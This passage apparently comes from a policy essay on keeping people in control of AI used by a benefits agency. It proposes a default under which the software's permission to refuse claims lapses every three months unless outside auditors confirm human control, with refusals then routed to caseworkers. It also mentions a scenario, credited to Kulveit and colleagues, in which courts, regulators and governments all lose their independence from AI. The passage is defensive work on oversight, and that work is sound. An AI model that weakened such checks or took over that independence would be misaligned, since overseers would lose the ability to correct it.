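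One possible reply is to commit early to a default action that takes effect unless somebody justifies stopping it. OpenAI's rule works this way for individual training runs. The agency's software could have permission to refuse claims for only three months at a time, and lose it automatically unless outside auditors confirmed that the agency had passed its drills and so shown that people were still in control. Delegation would then decrease if managers delayed, auditors resigned or ministers could not agree.

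The default must also be something a weakened agency can do. If the permission lapsed, the software could continue to approve claims but would have to send every refusal to a caseworker. If there was no decision within four weeks, the agency could pay the claimant provisionally. It would pay some people who were not entitled to benefits, but it would protect valid claimants without needing hundreds of new caseworkers at once. A power grid has no equally simple fallback, so its operators would need to keep enough trained staff and manual equipment to run it at reduced capacity.

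The agency should adopt the default early, while it still has experienced people who can design the drills and record what normal recovery looks like. Acting early also lets it reserve money for staff before their work seems unnecessary. It should rehearse the whole default, because a drill that tests only whether caseworkers notice a fault would not show whether anyone could handle the suspended refusals.

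People could still repeal the rule, and frequent false alarms would make this more likely, which is another reason to choose a first response that causes little disruption. The commitment is most credible when a body outside the agency, such as a court or a regulator, can enforce it and does not depend on the same software. If courts, regulators and governments all lost their independence from AI at the same time, as in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, no independent body could enforce the default.
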